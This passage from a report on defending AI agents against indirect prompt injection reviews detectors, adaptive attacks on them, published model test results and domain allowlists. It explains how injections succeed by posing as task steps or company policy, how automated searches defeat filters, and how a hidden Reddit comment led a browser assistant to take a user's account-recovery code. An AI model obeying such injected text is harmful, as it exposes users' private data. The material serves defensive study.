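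AlignSentinel applies the same idea to detection. As a language model processes a tool result, its attention values measure how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, including those in the user's request. Attention to the request tends to be weaker when the result contains a conflicting instruction. A small classifier uses these values to judge whether the result contains an instruction that conflicts with the task, one that supports it, or no instruction. Across eight subject areas and three open models, the better version flagged at most 1 per cent of harmless results and missed at most 3 per cent of injected ones. Prompt Guard 2 missed 70 to 100 per cent of injected results in the same areas. GPT-4o wrote the training and test material, which probably inflates AlignSentinel's scores, but AlignSentinel also made almost no errors on tool results from a benchmark that other researchers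 had built.

Adding the request to a detector's input isn't enough on its own. When Liu gave it to Sheltron, a small 2026 classifier, in a use its documentation doesn't cover, the share of harmless τ-bench results that it flagged rose from 4.4 to 69.7 per cent. On AgentDojo, Sheltron became better overall at ranking injected results above harmless ones, but at a 1 per cent false positive rate the share of injected results it caught fell from 20.1 to 9.0 per cent. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns that a detector can rank results well and still make poor decisions about which to allow or block.

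Larger judges that could see the user's request did better, catching 54 to 78 per cent of injections on the two agent benchmarks at the same false positive rate. Their results depended on the type of attack. One judge caught most of the injections hidden in code but only 1 per cent of those that changed how the agent answered the user's own question. Liu's prompt covered only unwanted actions, so a broader one might catch more injections, probably with more false alarms. Vague requests are a harder problem, because if a tenant tells the assistant to "deal with my post", almost any instruction in a letter could count as part of the task.

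### What checking against the task costs

Liu's judges have 7 to 8 billion parameters, roughly 25 times as many as the better small classifiers, and must run once for every tool result. If each call took one second and cost a tenth of a cent, 100,000 passages a day would need about 28 hours of computing time and cost $100. The user would also notice the delay, because an AgentDojo task involves three or four tool results on average and the agent has to wait for each verdict before it continues. AlignSentinel avoids a call to a large judge, but it needs attention values from inside the model, and most agents run on commercial models that don't expose them. RETA adds reasoning to every step and requires retraining the agent's model. MELON, a 2025 defence, runs the agent a second time in a masked form and compares the tool calls from the two runs, which roughly doubles the computing for each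 task.

It is cheaper to have a small classifier screen every passage and send only the ones it flags to a judge. In the worked example, the judge would read about 1,010 passages a day instead of 100,000. If it made errors at the rates Shi and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1, it would clear all but about six of the false alarms and keep nearly all of the 9.5 real injections, so most of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice, passages that confuse a classifier are likely to be harder for a judge too. The judge would also not receive the injections that the classifier misses, which amount to one every two days.

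## How well do filters hold when the attacker adapts?

Most of the scores in the last two sections come from static attacks. When researchers test the same kinds of filter with adaptive attacks, most do far worse.

In an early test on agents, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker had full access to the internals of both the agent's model and the defence. An algorithm with that access can calculate which changes to a string of tokens make a harmful tool call more likely and detection less likely. The researchers added such strings to the injections in 100 simulated cases and tried eight defences, including delimiters, task repetition and three detectors. The attack success rate exceeded 50 per cent against every defence. The ProtectAI classifier, which Shi and colleagues also tested,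 flagged 61 per cent of the original injections. After the strings were added, it flagged 1 per cent of the injections aimed at one agent and 10 per cent of those aimed at the other.

The agents ran on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. Nobody has this kind of access to a commercial model outside the company that makes it, so the study left open whether an attacker who can only send text and watch the result would do as well.

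### Twelve defences under sustained attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought would work best from automated search, reinforcement learning (training an attacking model by rewarding its successes), optimisation using a model's internals, and a contest for human attackers.

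Most of the results on agents come from the automated search, which runs in a loop. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes eight versions of an injection. The program plants each one in a tool result and runs the agent. A second model scores from 1 to 10 how close the agent came to doing what the attacker wanted. The program stores the better versions and gives some of them back to the first model, along with their scores and the agent's output, to help it write the next eight. The search can make up to 800 attempts on each case.

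The researchers ran the search on 80 cases from AgentDojo and counted a case as a success if any attempt worked. The table shows the results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column leaves out cases the search never broke.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
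| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Task repetition | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| ProtectAI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

Spotlighting and task repetition barely reduced the agent's performance, but they also hardly slowed the attacker's search. Three of the four detectors, including Google's commercial Model Armor, failed in at least 90 per cent of cases. PIGuard did best, failing in 71 per cent, but an agent using it completed only about half as many tasks as an undefended one.

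Results against static attacks were a poor predictor of results against adaptive ones. MELON and PIGuard both stopped every static attack, but the adaptive search still succeeded in most cases. The attack success rate rose most for spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, the model trained to disregard instructions in tool results, from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. GPT-5 Mini was more resistant. Static attacks on it never worked, even without a defence, while the search succeeded in 75 per cent of cases without a defence and 47 per cent with spotlighting. The researchers believe that a larger budget would break it too, but they didn't test this.

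Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's request as a step that the user's task required, or as routine company policy. Task repetition is a weak defence against this, because a model that focuses more on the user's task will also tend to complete its supposed first step. These injections are also hard to detect because they read like ordinary office mail, so a detection threshold low enough to catch them would also block many legitimate messages.

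The reinforcement-learning attack got past DataSentinel, the known-task test, by redefining the user's task instead of replacing it. For example, it turned a request to judge the mood of a text into a request to classify it as spam or not, with mood as one of the clues. The agent then did the attacker's task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

### How much help the attacker had

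These attackers had several advantages that a stranger posting on a renters' forum would lack. When they attacked a detector, they saw its confidence score after every attempt, so they could tell when a new wording was closer to getting through, even if the detector still blocked it. They could make hundreds of attempts without anyone noticing or shutting them out. They also saw the agent's output, whereas the forum poster may never learn whether a charity's assistant read the post.

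The researchers gave the attacker large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all. They argue that a defence offers no real security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day, whereas breaking encryption would take more computing power than anyone has. That is the right standard for a bank, or for anyone whose attackers will spend money. It is less useful for estimating how often a small charity would lose data in a year, which depends on who chooses to attack it.

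Some of the attacker's advantages made little difference. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search got past MELON in 76 per cent of cases without information about how the defence worked, and in 95 per cent with it. That information allowed the search to produce injections that behaved differently in MELON's masked run.

The human contest is better evidence because participants saw no detector scores and did not know which defence, if any, was in place. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. After submitting an injection, they could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls. People and the search both attacked 29 pairings of a case and a defence. At least one person succeeded on every pairing, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75 per cent. Counting a pairing as broken if anyone succeeded favours the attackers, since hundreds of people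 might attempt the same case, but a public assistant is also exposed to everyone who attacks it.

Most individual submissions failed, and their success rates are hard to interpret. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded with no defence and 23.8 per cent with Prompt Guard. A detector should not make an attack easier, so the difference probably reflects who attacked each version and how hard they tried. The same caution applies to the result that favours MELON, where the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on fell from 11.1 to 0.4 per cent.

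### Why a later study found a smaller gap

In June 2026, He and colleagues compared static and adaptive attacks on seven defences and found a smaller rise. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7 per cent with static attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. Each average uses the most successful attack against each defence. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rise was only 11.5 percentage points.

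The results behind the average vary widely. PIGuard and MELON had almost the same scores against static attacks, 5.7 and 6 per cent, but rose to 50 and 30 per cent against adaptive ones. Task repetition barely changed, from 25.5 to 27.5 per cent, and spotlighting rose from 45.7 to 52.5 per cent.

The attacks were also weaker. With no defence, the best adaptive attack succeeded in only 57.5 per cent of cases on Qwen3-4B, whereas the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded in every case on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack success rate against any defence could not have been much above 57.5 per cent, so an average of 41.8 per cent across the seven defences means that they stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Prompt Guard stopped none, PIGuard about an eighth, MELON nearly half and MetaSecAlign more than half.

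Several limits help explain why the attacks were weaker. The version of the search used by He and colleagues could make 200 attempts per case instead of 800, and two of the other attacks could make only 80. At least four of the six attacks used attacking models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The attackers could see what the agent did but not a detector's score.

The choice of test cases, by contrast, inflated the rise in attack success. The static figures cover 420 cases, but because adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases in which a simple static attack had already worked on the undefended model. These cases are easier to break, so some of the rise would have appeared without any adaptation. Each of the 40 cases also accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between defences mean little.

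RETA, the defence designed by He and colleagues, did best. It trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded in three of the 40 cases on Qwen3-4B. That result is encouraging for checking actions instead of text, but the designers ran the tests themselves, with the same limited attackers. In some of RETA's failures, the model's reasoning correctly identified the injected instruction as untrusted, but the model made the tool call anyway.

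### A perfect score and how to read it

One kind of filter appeared to withstand every attack in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, in a system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the attacker and the defended assistant, with its built-in safety filters off. The attacker used direct injection, sending ten messages a round in the chat for up to 500 rounds. It rewrote the messages that worked best and learned from the replies.

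Ordinary code scored each reply for leaks. Each secret that appeared word for word added 0.30 to the score, the assistant's name added 0.10, and each run of seven or more words copied from the system prompt added 0.05. The researchers treated a defence as broken when a single reply scored 0.9 or more, which usually meant that all three secrets had leaked.

| Configuration | Round in which it broke | Messages sent by then |
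|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9 | 90 |
| Pattern matching plus a judge on the input | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 | 490 |
| Delimiters | 84 | 840 |
| Stated priority levels | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 | 2,770 |
| All layers except the output check | Did not break | 5,000 |
| Output check alone | No recorded leak | 5,000 per run |
| All layers with the output check | No recorded leak | 5,000 per run |

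Each of the five defences that broke seems to have had only one long run, so their exact order is not very reliable. The pattern over time is more useful. The attacker usually got almost nothing for dozens or hundreds of rounds, then everything in one reply. Putting security rules at both ends of the prompt looked strong after 25 rounds, when the worst leak had scored 0.05. By round 277 the worst score was 0.95, but a developer who stopped after 250 messages would have seen no sign of this.

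The output check was code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran it three times alone and three times with all the other layers, for 500 rounds each, and recorded no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks. Six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000, so 15,000 is probably the total for each configuration.

The check and the scoring code both looked for matching strings. The check blocked any reply that contained a secret word for word. If the model spelled the secret out letter by letter, encoded it in a format such as Base64, or described it in other words, the check could let the reply through and the scoring code would give it zero. The experiment could therefore hardly have recorded a leak past the check, whatever the model revealed. The attacker also used these scores to decide which messages to develop further, so it was unlikely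 to build on a message that produced an encoded leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoding and paraphrase would escape both pieces of code, but they list this under future work and claim "zero leaks" in their abstract.

The result does support the narrower but useful claim that code can stop every plain copy of a secret if the secret is a known string and the attacker needs it in exactly that form. This holds regardless of what led the model to produce the copy. It applies to an access token but not to a tenant's medical history, which a reply can disclose in any number of ways. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says it is still unknown whether code defences that restrict an agent's actions survive strong adaptive attacks.

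Deep and colleagues' results suggest that several weak filters together can be much harder to beat than any one of them. Each layer other than the output check had broken within 2,770 messages on its own. With all of those layers combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst score was 0.10. One secret would have scored 0.30, so no reply contained a secret in readable form. These figures are more favourable to layered filters than the researchers' own conclusion, which is that the model cannot be trusted to protect itself and only checks in code will do. However, the scoring code's blind spot applies here as well, and the researchers did not measure how many honest requests the full stack refused.

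*The Attacker Moves Second* reports less hopeful results, with attacks still getting through when the researchers combined several detectors. Its attackers had more information, including the detectors' scores.

Six of the seven researchers on the Deep paper list addresses at Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. The abstract recommends keeping sensitive systems away from the public until tools like Swept AI have verified them. This commercial interest is a reason to scrutinize the claim that every other defence fails. The problem with the output check is a flaw in the measurement, which the commercial interest doesn't explain.

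### Current models and repeated attempts

Developers now publish some injection results in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the main comparison, from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, 5.5 per cent against its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

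These large differences suggest that training can do more than the adaptive studies of 2025 implied, but they come from results that a developer chose to publish about its own product. Developers also don't all test the same thing. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports only a static test of how well the model resists known attacks that arrive through connectors, the links to a user's other services.

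The number of attempts matters as much as the model. With a chance *p* per attempt and *n* independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which gives the earlier figure of 63 per cent for 100 attempts at 1 per cent each. Some published figures include both a single-attempt rate and a rate after many attempts, so it's possible to check how well the formula fits. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat.

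| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

Repetition helped the attacker a great deal in every row, but always less than the formula predicts, probably because some cases are much easier to break than others. If one case in 100 always breaks and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1 per cent on a single attempt and still 1 per cent after 100 attempts on each case. If every case instead had a 1 per cent chance of breaking on each attempt, the rate would climb to 63 per cent. Real systems lie somewhere between, and an attacker who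 learns from each failure raises the rate. A developer therefore can't work out from a single-attempt rate how a system will fare against a persistent attacker, even with the formula.

Results also depend on the type of system. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any safeguards. The figures in the table are for the same model operating a graphical interface.

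Anthropic also adds safeguards around its models, and some of its tests measure their effect. It tested its Chrome extension with an adaptive attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reports that 8.0 per cent of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6 per cent with the original safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. These are shares of attacks, so they don't show how many environments were eventually breached. In a later browser test of Opus 4.8 with reasoning on, VentureBeat reports that 31.5 per cent of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios, though that result may include the effect of the safeguards.

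Safeguards seemed less effective against persistent attackers. When the attacker had 200 attempts on Opus 4.6's graphical interface, safeguards reduced the success rate only from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent.

A more recent study, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to attack a range of models. The most robust was Gemini 4 Argon itself, which resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66 per cent when it could use its full budget. The attacker kept a database of strategies, so it could apply what it had learned on one case to the next. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the attacks and cases differ. But they show that the attacker also improves with each new model, and that a low attack success rate against last year's attacker may not last.

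### What filters are still good for

Most attackers don't run an 800-attempt search. Khodayari and colleagues found that a few dozen templates accounted for nearly all the injections they confirmed on the public web, and static tests measure how well filters stop this kind of copied text. PIGuard and MELON reduced the success rate of the static attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30 per cent to zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* calls detectors limited but still useful, because they are easy to add and stop some crude attacks.

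Filters also force attackers to make more attempts. PIGuard raised the median number needed against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46, even leaving out the cases the search never broke. In the Opus 4.8 browser test, Anthropic's safeguards reduced the success rate from 31.5 to 0.5 per cent. If attempts were independent, that would raise the average number needed from about three to 200. On a system that keeps logs, staff would have a fair chance of noticing 200 attempts from one source.

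Filters differ in how much they interfere with the agent's work. Prompt Guard let the agent finish almost as many tasks as before but stopped very few of the static attacks in the same test, while PIGuard stopped all of them but nearly halved the number of tasks completed. A charity that installed PIGuard at that setting would probably soon switch it off. False positive rates like these are a practical weakness of filters, whether or not a determined attacker can beat them.

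The defender can't always see the extra attempts. Anyone can download several of these detectors, including PIGuard and Prompt Guard, and an attacker who guesses which one the charity uses can practise on a private copy. If the resulting text also works on the real assistant, the charity's logs will contain only one ordinary-looking forum page that the detector passed as safe.

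## What does limiting retrieval to chosen domains prevent?

An attacker can reword an injection until it gets past a detector, but rewording doesn't help against a domain list, because ordinary code checks only the page's address and keeps excluded pages from the model. The protection therefore depends on where attackers can place text and on whether the list matches the addresses its author intended.

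### How Anthropic's tools match addresses

Anthropic gives developers two web tools for its models. Web search runs a query and returns results, while web fetch opens the page at a given address. Each accepts either an allowlist or a blocklist of domains, and Anthropic's *Server tools* describes the matching rules.

The basic entry is a domain such as example.com, without "https://". It also matches every subdomain, such as docs.example.com. An entry for docs.example.com matches neither example.com nor api.example.com. For web search, an entry can also include a path, so example.com/blog matches example.com/blog/post-1. An asterisk can stand for part of a path but not for part of a domain.

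Web fetch checks only the domain, and an entry with a path never matches. The table shows how these rules apply to a fictional advice site that also runs a renters' forum.

| List entry | Address | Web search | Web fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| advice.example | advice.example/guides/repainting | Match | Match |
| advice.example | forum.advice.example/thread-12 | Match | Match |
| guides.advice.example | forum.advice.example/thread-12 | No match | No match |
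| advice.example/guides | advice.example/guides/repainting | Match | No match |
| advice.example/guides | advice.example/news | No match | No match |
| advice.example/*/deposits | advice.example/england/deposits | Match | No match |
| *.advice.example | Any address | Request rejected | Request rejected |

An allowlist entry for the whole site also allows its forum, where anybody can post. If the charity's entry covers only the path to the guides, forum threads no longer appear in search results, but web fetch ignores that entry.

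The rule implies, though Anthropic doesn't say so, that an allowlist for web fetch containing only entries with paths blocks every page, because no address can match. For the same reason, a blocklist of those entries blocks nothing. The blocklist mistake is harder to notice than the allowlist mistake, which someone will spot the first time the assistant fails to open a page. An administrator who blocks advice.example/forum in both web search and web fetch will see the forum disappear from search results and may assume that the assistant can't read it, although web fetch will still open any thread whose address turns up. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* listed paths as supported, so some existing blocklists may have this gap.

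As a second restriction, web fetch opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as in the user's message or earlier results. This stops the model from opening an address it made up, but a link to the forum on a permitted page would probably get round it. Willison considers an allowlist a much stronger protection, though his concern is data leaving the system.

A request that includes both an allowlist and a blocklist for the same tool returns an error. The charity therefore can't allow advice.example and exclude its forum. It has to list each subdomain it wants. If the guides are on the main domain, any entry that lets web fetch open them also lets it open the forum.

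The lists for search and fetch are also separate settings, and in some products different organisations control them. Anthropic's *web tools* explains that when Claude Desktop runs through another company's service, search depends on that company, while fetch depends on the customer's allowlist. Setting that allowlist therefore doesn't limit search.

### OpenAI's filter

OpenAI's *Web search* describes a similar filter, which accepts up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains. Entries also cover subdomains, but the page gives no rule for paths or wildcards, so it's safer to assume that the filter can't separate two parts of one domain. The older preview version of the search tool doesn't support the filter.

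The wording suggests a choice between the two lists, but OpenAI's sample code sets both. It allows five medical sites and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. None of the blocked sites is among the five, so the sample doesn't show which list takes precedence for a site on both.

A list may also fail to work as documented. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases, with counts from 5 to 65 in other runs. Someone who replied couldn't reproduce the problem, and the user didn't see it again in two or three more runs. The user was also unsure whether a listed address meant that the search had used a blocked page. This is weak evidence of a fault, but it's a good reason to test a new list by running typical questions and checking every source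 returned.

### What stays out, and what attackers can still reach

An allowlist keeps out text from every site that isn't on it, including sites an attacker hasn't created yet. An attacker can get round a blocklist by registering another domain.

Even a crude allowlist of popular sites would exclude many of the injections now on the web. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates among the 10,000 most popular domains than among less popular ones, and rates rose sharply beyond the top 100,000. But sites for job listings, shopping, web hosting and phone services had raised rates even at some of the higher ranks. An allowlist also doesn't stop someone who wants the charity's files from looking for a way to place an injection on the sites the charity reads.

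Blocking pages known to contain injections may remain useful for longer than expected. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of pages that contained injections in October 2025, and 65 per cent of the copies from a year earlier already contained one. This figure overstates how long a typical injection lasts, though, because a survey on any given day is more likely to include long-lived ones.

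Comments and reviews are the easiest way to get an injection onto an allowed site. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* documents an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in assistant. In a demonstration with no real victim, Brave's researchers hid an injection behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment, then asked Comet to summarise the page. According to Willison, the comment could make Comet find the user's email address in another tab, start an account recovery and collect the code from the user's open Gmail session. Perplexity tried to fix the flaw, but Brave later reported that the fixes had failed. A domain list that included Reddit would have let the page through.

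Online shops have the same weakness. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a program that summarises product reviews on a shop's website. Even if the shop is honest, any reviewer can plant an instruction to praise one product or disparage another. That program has no tools, so the worst outcome is a misleading summary, but the charity's assistant could do more damage after reading the same kind of text.

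A page on a chosen domain can still be retrieved after an intruder has edited it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) cites EIA, by Liao and colleagues (2025), which examined whether compromised websites could make web agents disclose their users' private information.

**A lapsed domain** is a risk because an allowlist records domain names but not their owners. If a small advice service closes and stops paying for its domain, the next buyer controls a domain on the charity's allowlist. An abandoned subdomain can cause the same problem if it still points to a hosting account that a stranger can claim.

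**Redirects** send a visitor from one address to another. If the software checks only the first address, an allowed page can forward the assistant to a site outside the list, so the software needs to check the destination too. According to *network web tools*, an unofficial guide to the coding agent Claude Code, the agent's fetch tool doesn't automatically follow redirects to a different host. It reports the new address and requires a second fetch, so the software can check that address against the list.

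**Look-alike characters** are mainly a problem for blocklists. Anthropic gives the example of amazon.com spelled with a Cyrillic "а". Blocking the real site doesn't block the imitation, but an allowlist containing the real name does. The allowlist fails if an administrator accidentally pastes in the imitation, or possibly if two parts of the software convert unusual characters differently. Anthropic recommends using plain ASCII names where possible and regularly checking lists for suspicious characters.

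**Syndicated text** comes from one organisation and appears on another's site. Newspapers reprint agency stories and press releases, and a council page may include a feed from a local partner. An attacker who gets text into the feed doesn't need access to the council's site, because the page showing the feed is on an allowed domain.

### The nearest experiments

No published experiment seems to have measured how often injected commands succeed with and without a domain list. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) comes closest. Deep-research agents run many searches for one question and write a report that cites what they found. The study tested three open-source agents on 176 questions across 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel a subscription.

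Eight sites where users create the content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17 to 23 per cent of the pages the agents retrieved. The same pages often came up for differently worded questions, so an attacker could choose a page to edit without knowing what any user would ask.

Zhang and colleagues simulated an attack without touching the live web by intercepting the search results. Whenever one frequently retrieved page appeared, they added about 13 words to its entry, promoting a product or business that doesn't exist. The agents' reports mentioned the invented name in 22 to 37 per cent of runs. After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said people were already attempting such attacks. The researchers then simulated one with 460 questions about supplements, and 46 of the reports named an invented compound.

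No report mentioned an invented name unless the agent had retrieved the altered page, so the success rate is a product of two probabilities:

Pr(mention) = Pr(page retrieved) × Pr(mention, given that the page was retrieved)

For Co-STORM, one of the agents, this is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. A domain list changes only the first factor, reducing it to zero for pages on excluded sites and leaving it unchanged for pages on allowed sites.

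Zhang and colleagues also ran Co-STORM with all eight sites on a blocklist. They report no attack runs with the blocklist in place. The formula gives a success rate of zero for text on those eight sites, but an attack run could still have been informative if the attacker had been free to use other sites. The researchers note that the list misses smaller forums and compromised pages.

Also, the planted text was advertising and contained no command. The agents mistook it for honest information, which is a different failure from prompt injection. An agent would retrieve a page just as often if the added text were a command, but it might be much less likely to act on that text, so the 22 to 37 per cent is weak evidence about injection.

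In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) used injected instructions but screened pages by a score instead of by domain. The score combines a page's relevance to the query with signs of search manipulation and instruction-like wording. The software replaces pages that score above a threshold with pages from further down the search results. The researchers planted pages in a collection of scientific abstracts and counted how often one reached the top ten. With a standard keyword search, screening cut this from 94 to 16 per cent of cases and barely changed the ranking of harmless documents.

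The experiment then tested whether two small models would follow the injections in 104 cases. It confirmed no successful attacks even without screening, so it can't show whether screening made attacks less successful. Reducing the number of planted pages may not reduce successful attacks equally, because the pages that still get through may be the more persuasive ones. In one configuration, injections phrased as questions about a text's sentiment still reached the model in half of cases after screening.

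### What a short list costs

Blocking the eight sites left Co-STORM with fewer sources, since it didn't run extra searches to replace them.

| Average per question | No blocklist | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length of the report in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

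According to the abstract, blocking degrades the reports, but measured quality fell by only 0.04 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that the score, which a language model assigns, mostly reflects how well the agent writes and doesn't capture the value of first-hand accounts. That's plausible, but they don't measure the loss any other way.

The amount of useful information lost probably varies a lot by subject. One agent repeatedly retrieved 48 pages from the eight sites for questions about cancelling an internet contract, but only one page for questions about weight-loss supplements. If the charity excluded forums, a tenant who asks what the law says about repainting would lose little, because official guidance covers the point, but one who asks how a particular letting agent treats deposits might find an answer only on the renters' forum.

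Someone also has to keep the list up to date, adding new addresses when organisations change theirs and removing any that have lapsed. OpenAI limits the list to 100 entries, and according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a search can fail if the list is very long. England alone has more than 300 councils, so the charity couldn't list them one by one in OpenAI's filter. But most of their web addresses end in gov.uk, and under the subdomain rule a single entry for gov.uk should cover those.

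That entry would be easy to maintain, but it would admit hundreds of separately run sites. Many councils publish residents' comments on planning applications, so text from members of the public would reach the assistant from a government address. The charity may have good reason to trust a council as a publisher, but the council did not write those comments and may not have read them closely.

A shorter list of allowed domains also makes it more likely that a search finds nothing. Anthropic's tool then returns an empty result rather than an error, and the assistant may answer from memory without telling the tenant.

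A domain list can't separate an article from the comments below it on the same page. The charity could remove the comment section before the page reaches the model, if the page's code marks it clearly. It could also keep web pages entirely separate from the case files. For research that involves private records, OpenAI advises developers to search the public web and look up the records in separate requests. That advice applies even if every site on the list is reputable.

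## What does limiting retrieval by jurisdiction prevent?

England and Scotland have separate tenancy legislation, so an accurate guide from a reputable English site may mislead a tenant in Glasgow who asks whether her landlord can evict her without giving a reason. The guide will probably match her question closely, because guides in both countries use the same words, such as "landlord", "notice" and "reason". A filter on jurisdiction, the territory or legal system whose law applies, can keep the English guide from reaching the model.

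Magesh, Surani and colleagues point out in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) that most retrieval systems choose documents by textual similarity, whereas the applicable legal rule also depends on place and time. According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), legal AI tools without retrieval used to invent citations, while tools with retrieval tend to cite real documents incorrectly. Magesh and colleagues consider the second kind of error potentially more dangerous because it is harder to spot.

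### How a metadata filter works

In a similarity search, the software splits each document into passages, and a model converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the question in the same way and ranks the passages by how close they are to it. A common measure treats two embeddings, *a* and *b*, as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

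similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The similarity score between a question and a passage is highest, at 1, when their vectors point the same way. A country's name is only a word or two in a passage, so it may barely change the score. Adding "I am in Scotland" to the question may move Scottish passages up the ranking, but it doesn't exclude passages about other countries.

A metadata filter checks the labels stored with each embedding against a condition such as "country = Scotland". Ordinary code does this check, so it excludes a passage labelled "England" however well the passage matches the question. Legal databases have long worked this way. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) notes that exact search conditions and curated metadata typically handle jurisdiction, whereas newer retrieval methods sometimes return similar but irrelevant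 cases.

### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose the charity's library covers both countries and the software retrieves ten passages for each question. For the eviction question, eight of the ten nearest passages are English and two are Scottish.

| Order | Passages for a tenant in England | Passages for a tenant in Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| Search first, then filter | 8 | 2 |
| Filter first, then search | 10 | 10 |

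If the software filters after the search, the Scottish tenant's answer depends on the two Scottish passages in the top ten, even if the library holds dozens of other good ones that ranked lower. If all ten had been English, she would have got no passages. The English tenant is hardly affected, so filtering after the search mainly harms people whose jurisdiction makes up a small part of the library.

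Retrieving more passages before filtering helps. If one in five is Scottish, the software must retrieve about 50 to keep ten. But the share varies by question, so no fixed number is always enough.

Filtering first avoids the problem by comparing the question only with Scottish passages. But the search returns ten passages even if only six are about eviction, so the charity may want a minimum similarity score. Large libraries also tend to use an index that finds near matches without comparing every passage, and a filter that excludes most of the library can slow that index or make it miss good matches.

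### Why one label isn't enough

Limiting retrieval to "country = Scotland" would exclude too much, because some Acts of the UK Parliament also apply there. Others apply only in part of the UK. In EU countries, EU law takes precedence over national law. In the United States, federal law applies alongside state law, and federal appeals courts, each covering a region called a circuit, can interpret the same federal statute differently. Magesh and colleagues used a test question about whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. A good answer needs both the federal statute and the Sixth Circuit's decisions.

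Local rules can matter as well. *Place Matters* (2025) compares AI answers to legal questions set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. It names the city in each question because council rules settle some issues, such as planning.

The charity could instead list every place where each passage applies and keep a passage if the tenant's country is on its list. The table shows this for an invented library.

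| Passage | Applies in | Kept for a tenant in Scotland? |
|---|---|---|
| English eviction guide | England | Yes, if the list is wrong; otherwise no |
| Scottish eviction guide | Scotland | Yes |
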